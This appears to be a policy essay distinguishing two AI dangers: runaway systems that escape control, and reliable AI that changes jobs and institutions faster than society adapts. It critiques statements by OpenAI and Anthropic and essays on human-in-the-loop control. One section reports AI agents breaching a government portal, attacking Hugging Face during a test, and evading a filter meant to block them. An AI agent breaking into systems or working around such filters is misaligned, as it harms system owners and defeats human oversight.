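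A capability limit does much less to slow change in society than to contain one runaway system. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over society through many sensible decisions to use AI that follows instructions. OpenAI's limit restricts how far AI may exceed human abilities, so it may not stop AI from matching them. The bookkeeper who had retrained as a paralegal could lose that job too before AI reached the limit.

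OpenAI's statement is therefore ambiguous. It supports a claim about runaway systems, but its title suggests a broader one. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, is harsher. His short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A limit that rises can still restrain a company if someone independent decides when to raise it. But Altman and Brockman leave enforcement open, so Downes has a point for now.

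### What has to keep up

In June 2026, both companies named the two dangers together. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. Four days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, proposed an international organisation that could slow the frontier when needed so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace".

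A slowdown can address both dangers, so it isn't a mistake to mention both, but it is hard to know when the slowdown should end. Suppose alignment researchers need one more year, but schools, courts and tax offices need five. A government that cared only about runaway systems would let development resume after one year, while one that also wanted society to catch up might wait five. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company may have to solve serious "alignment, safety, or societal problems" before it goes further. The word "or" suggests that an unsolved problem of any of these kinds could justify waiting. Anthropic acknowledges that a credible pause needs agreed rules for starting and ending it, but doesn't propose any.

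Anthropic otherwise distinguishes the two dangers well. It expects major changes in the world even if AI never became more capable than it was in June. In Project Glasswing, for example, one of its models found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and people struggled to fix them fast enough. Anthropic also expects a company of 100 people to be increasingly able to do the work of 1,000 with existing models. But it argues that even full recursive self-improvement wouldn't immediately change how societies are organised, because more intelligence can't bring an election forward or reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

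Anthropic's statement clearly distinguishes the two dangers, although the proposal is incomplete. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own code and research, and Anthropic uses it mainly to support claims about the speed of AI development, to which it is relevant.

OpenAI's claim is more ambiguous because two of Altman and Pachocki's three main goals are to "accelerate the economy" and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", meaning an AI roughly as capable as a person at most mental work. The second goal would bring the number of operators close to its maximum. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes the call for a possible slowdown as somewhat awkward alongside these goals. It also cites DeployCo, an OpenAI subsidiary that sends engineers into other companies to build AI into their work.

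Altman and Pachocki may want society to adapt faster rather than change more slowly, which would make their plan consistent. They define AI resilience as the organisations and systems that help a society withstand disruption and recover from it. They compare these to the seat belts, driving licences and traffic laws that made cars safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison is good but not very comforting, because the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. To keep pace with AI while OpenAI speeds up its spread, society will have to respond much faster than it did to the car.

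OpenAI used to make the case about society more directly. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for a gradual transition because it would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. The company's method was to release a series of steadily more powerful systems. This makes each step smaller but doesn't necessarily slow the overall change. Twelve releases in a year, each 6 percent better than the last, would roughly double a model's performance, just as one large release could. The smaller steps give people earlier warning but no more time to adjust to the full change.

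### Human contact as a brake

In their forum essay *Keep humans in the loop*, Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain use "loop" to mean any social system, such as a government, a market or a school. They point out that AI developers use "human-in-the-loop" much more narrowly.

Mckernon and Shovelain are concerned with coordination failures, in which everyone acts reasonably but ends up worse off. For example, if one country cuts taxes to attract rich people and their businesses, others follow, and they all end up with lower taxes than they wanted. Mckernon and Shovelain argue that such failures would be worse without people inside the system. Workers object to harmful orders, managers listen to them, and customers and regulators push back. People can soften the outcome if they have some influence and care about those they deal with, and replacing them with machines removes that protection.

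If this is right, it connects one person's approval to what happens in a whole society. The essay's discussion of military robots suggests a way to test the idea. Suppose a government needs 1,000 soldiers to drive protesters from a square, and the operation fails if 300 refuse, so more than 700 must agree to take part. If ten operators with armed drones could do the same job, the government would need only ten willing people. A person approves every action in both cases, but each operator releases the work of 100 soldiers. Small batches can therefore protect a society by making large projects depend on the consent of many people.

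The protection has limits, since human ministers run the countries that undercut one another's taxes, and human officials ran the American cities that competed to attract Amazon's second headquarters. Mckernon and Shovelain claim only that people make such failures less severe, but they support this with examples instead of comparing similar systems with more and fewer people in them. Kindness can also put a firm at a disadvantage. For example, a bookkeeping firm that kept taking trainees out of concern for them might lose its clients to a cheaper rival.

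For human approval to slow change in society, the approver must also have power over the decisions that cause the change. A bookkeeper who approves ledgers may care a great deal about the trainees her firm no longer hires. Her approval protects her client, but rejecting a ledger won't get the trainees a job, because somebody else decides whether to hire them.

The mechanism also doesn't address pace very well. Mckernon and Shovelain picture a social system as a network and would rather automate the jobs of people at its edges than of those who connect many others. They consider solitary work, such as data entry, fairly safe to automate. Drafting ledgers is also mostly solitary, so the bookkeepers' system might well fit their advice, even if it removed jobs four times as fast as the country could retrain people.

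The essay is less careful when it turns to AI development. Among other proposals, it recommends debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue about a question and a human judge picks the winner. This might help to train a system that does what people want. But the judge doesn't deal with rival companies or with the people their products affect, so her empathy can't soften a race between those companies. Mckernon and Shovelain admit that the proposals aren't sufficient. Overall, the essay is ambiguous, because its account of social systems shows a real but narrow connection between the two levels, while its advice on AI development uses the same phrase for something that doesn't connect them.

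### Rapid adoption and escaped agents

Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that fear of falling behind competitors does not justify rapid adoption unless the safeguards that keep people "firmly in control" keep pace. The article appeared on The Loop, the blog of the European Consortium for Political Research.

Most of their recent evidence concerns AI agents that broke into computer systems or worked around restrictions. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they cite an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government Medicare portal. Other OpenAI agents reached a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times, working around a filter meant to block them. An AI tool for testing security exposed data on more than 65,000 people at South Korean financial institutions.

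On the most favourable reading, "rapid adoption" means that people are putting unreliable agents in more and more places. If one agent in 1,000 causes a serious incident each year, ten thousand agents would cause ten incidents a year, and a million would cause a thousand. To keep the number at ten, developers would have to make each agent 100 times safer. On this reading, control does have to keep up with adoption, and the claim is a reasonable one about runaway systems.

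But much of the evidence doesn't concern adoption. The attack on Hugging Face came from a company's internal evaluation, and the break-ins that Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed happened during security tests. None of these incidents happened because a school or office adopted AI too early, so slower adoption would not have prevented them. The article also gives a Microsoft estimate that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population uses AI, but that figure doesn't show how fast the share is rising or whether people are coping.

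Two historical examples in the article involve different dangers. Steam boilers went on exploding into the early 1900s while industrialists argued that innovation was too fast for rules. Each boiler that exploded was a machine its operators had failed to control, and more boilers meant more explosions. With social media, by contrast, Torreggiani and colleagues cite internal documents suggesting that the companies knew about the harm to young people. If so, people were in control of the platforms and chose to continue despite the harm.

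The article therefore confuses the two dangers, although both are worth worrying about. It starts with how fast society adopts AI, supports its case largely with examples of agents that escaped control, and then offers human control as the answer to both problems. Its most promising idea is a project in which teachers, students and researchers test AI in education before it spreads. Such trials could delay adoption, and they could reveal harms that a person approving any single AI action would miss, such as pupils gradually ceasing to learn to write.

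### Three errors, and when the reasoning would hold

People who confuse the two dangers tend to make one of three flawed arguments. Each starts from a true statement and would be sound under conditions that often don't hold.

One mistake is to conclude that society moves at a human pace because each operator does. This is roughly right if the number of operators, the amount each can approve at once and the effect of each unit of work stay the same. If a town has only one notary, who must read every contract aloud, its people can sign only so many contracts. The conclusion fails if the town can license fifty more notaries, or if each notary may approve a thousand contracts at once.

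Another confusion is to use evidence about one system to support a claim about society. This works when the harm to society is the sum of separate failures. For example, an inspector who knows how often one boiler explodes and how many boilers there are can estimate the number of explosions. But an audit showing that bookkeepers catch 99 percent of AI mistakes would not show whether the bookkeepers who were dismissed because the system works well can find other jobs.

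The reverse error is to infer from slow adoption that no system can run away. "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for slow adoption. It argues separately that people can keep control of AI, but a hurried reader could easily take the first argument as proof of the second. About 22 percent of American firms used AI in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If only 2 percent had used it, OpenAI could still have run the test, and its agents could still have attacked Hugging Face. Slow adoption would make a laboratory safer only if the laboratory needed many customers to build dangerous systems, for instance to pay for computers.

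### A confused claim, corrected

The central claim by Torreggiani and colleagues needs two changes. It has to separate accidents from the effects of AI that works properly, and it has to give each problem a remedy that fits. A true version could read:

Better human control can keep accidents from increasing as AI agents spread, but only if each agent becomes safer at least as fast as the number of agents grows. Such control does not stop reliable AI from changing schools and jobs faster than people can adjust. To prevent that, a country must slow the spread of AI or become better able to adapt.

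This version is less stirring than the original, but people can check it. A safety agency could track serious incidents relative to the number of agents in use, and a labour ministry could track Levy Yeyati's congestion index. If incidents fell while the queue for retraining grew, the agency could fairly report success while the ministry asked for help.
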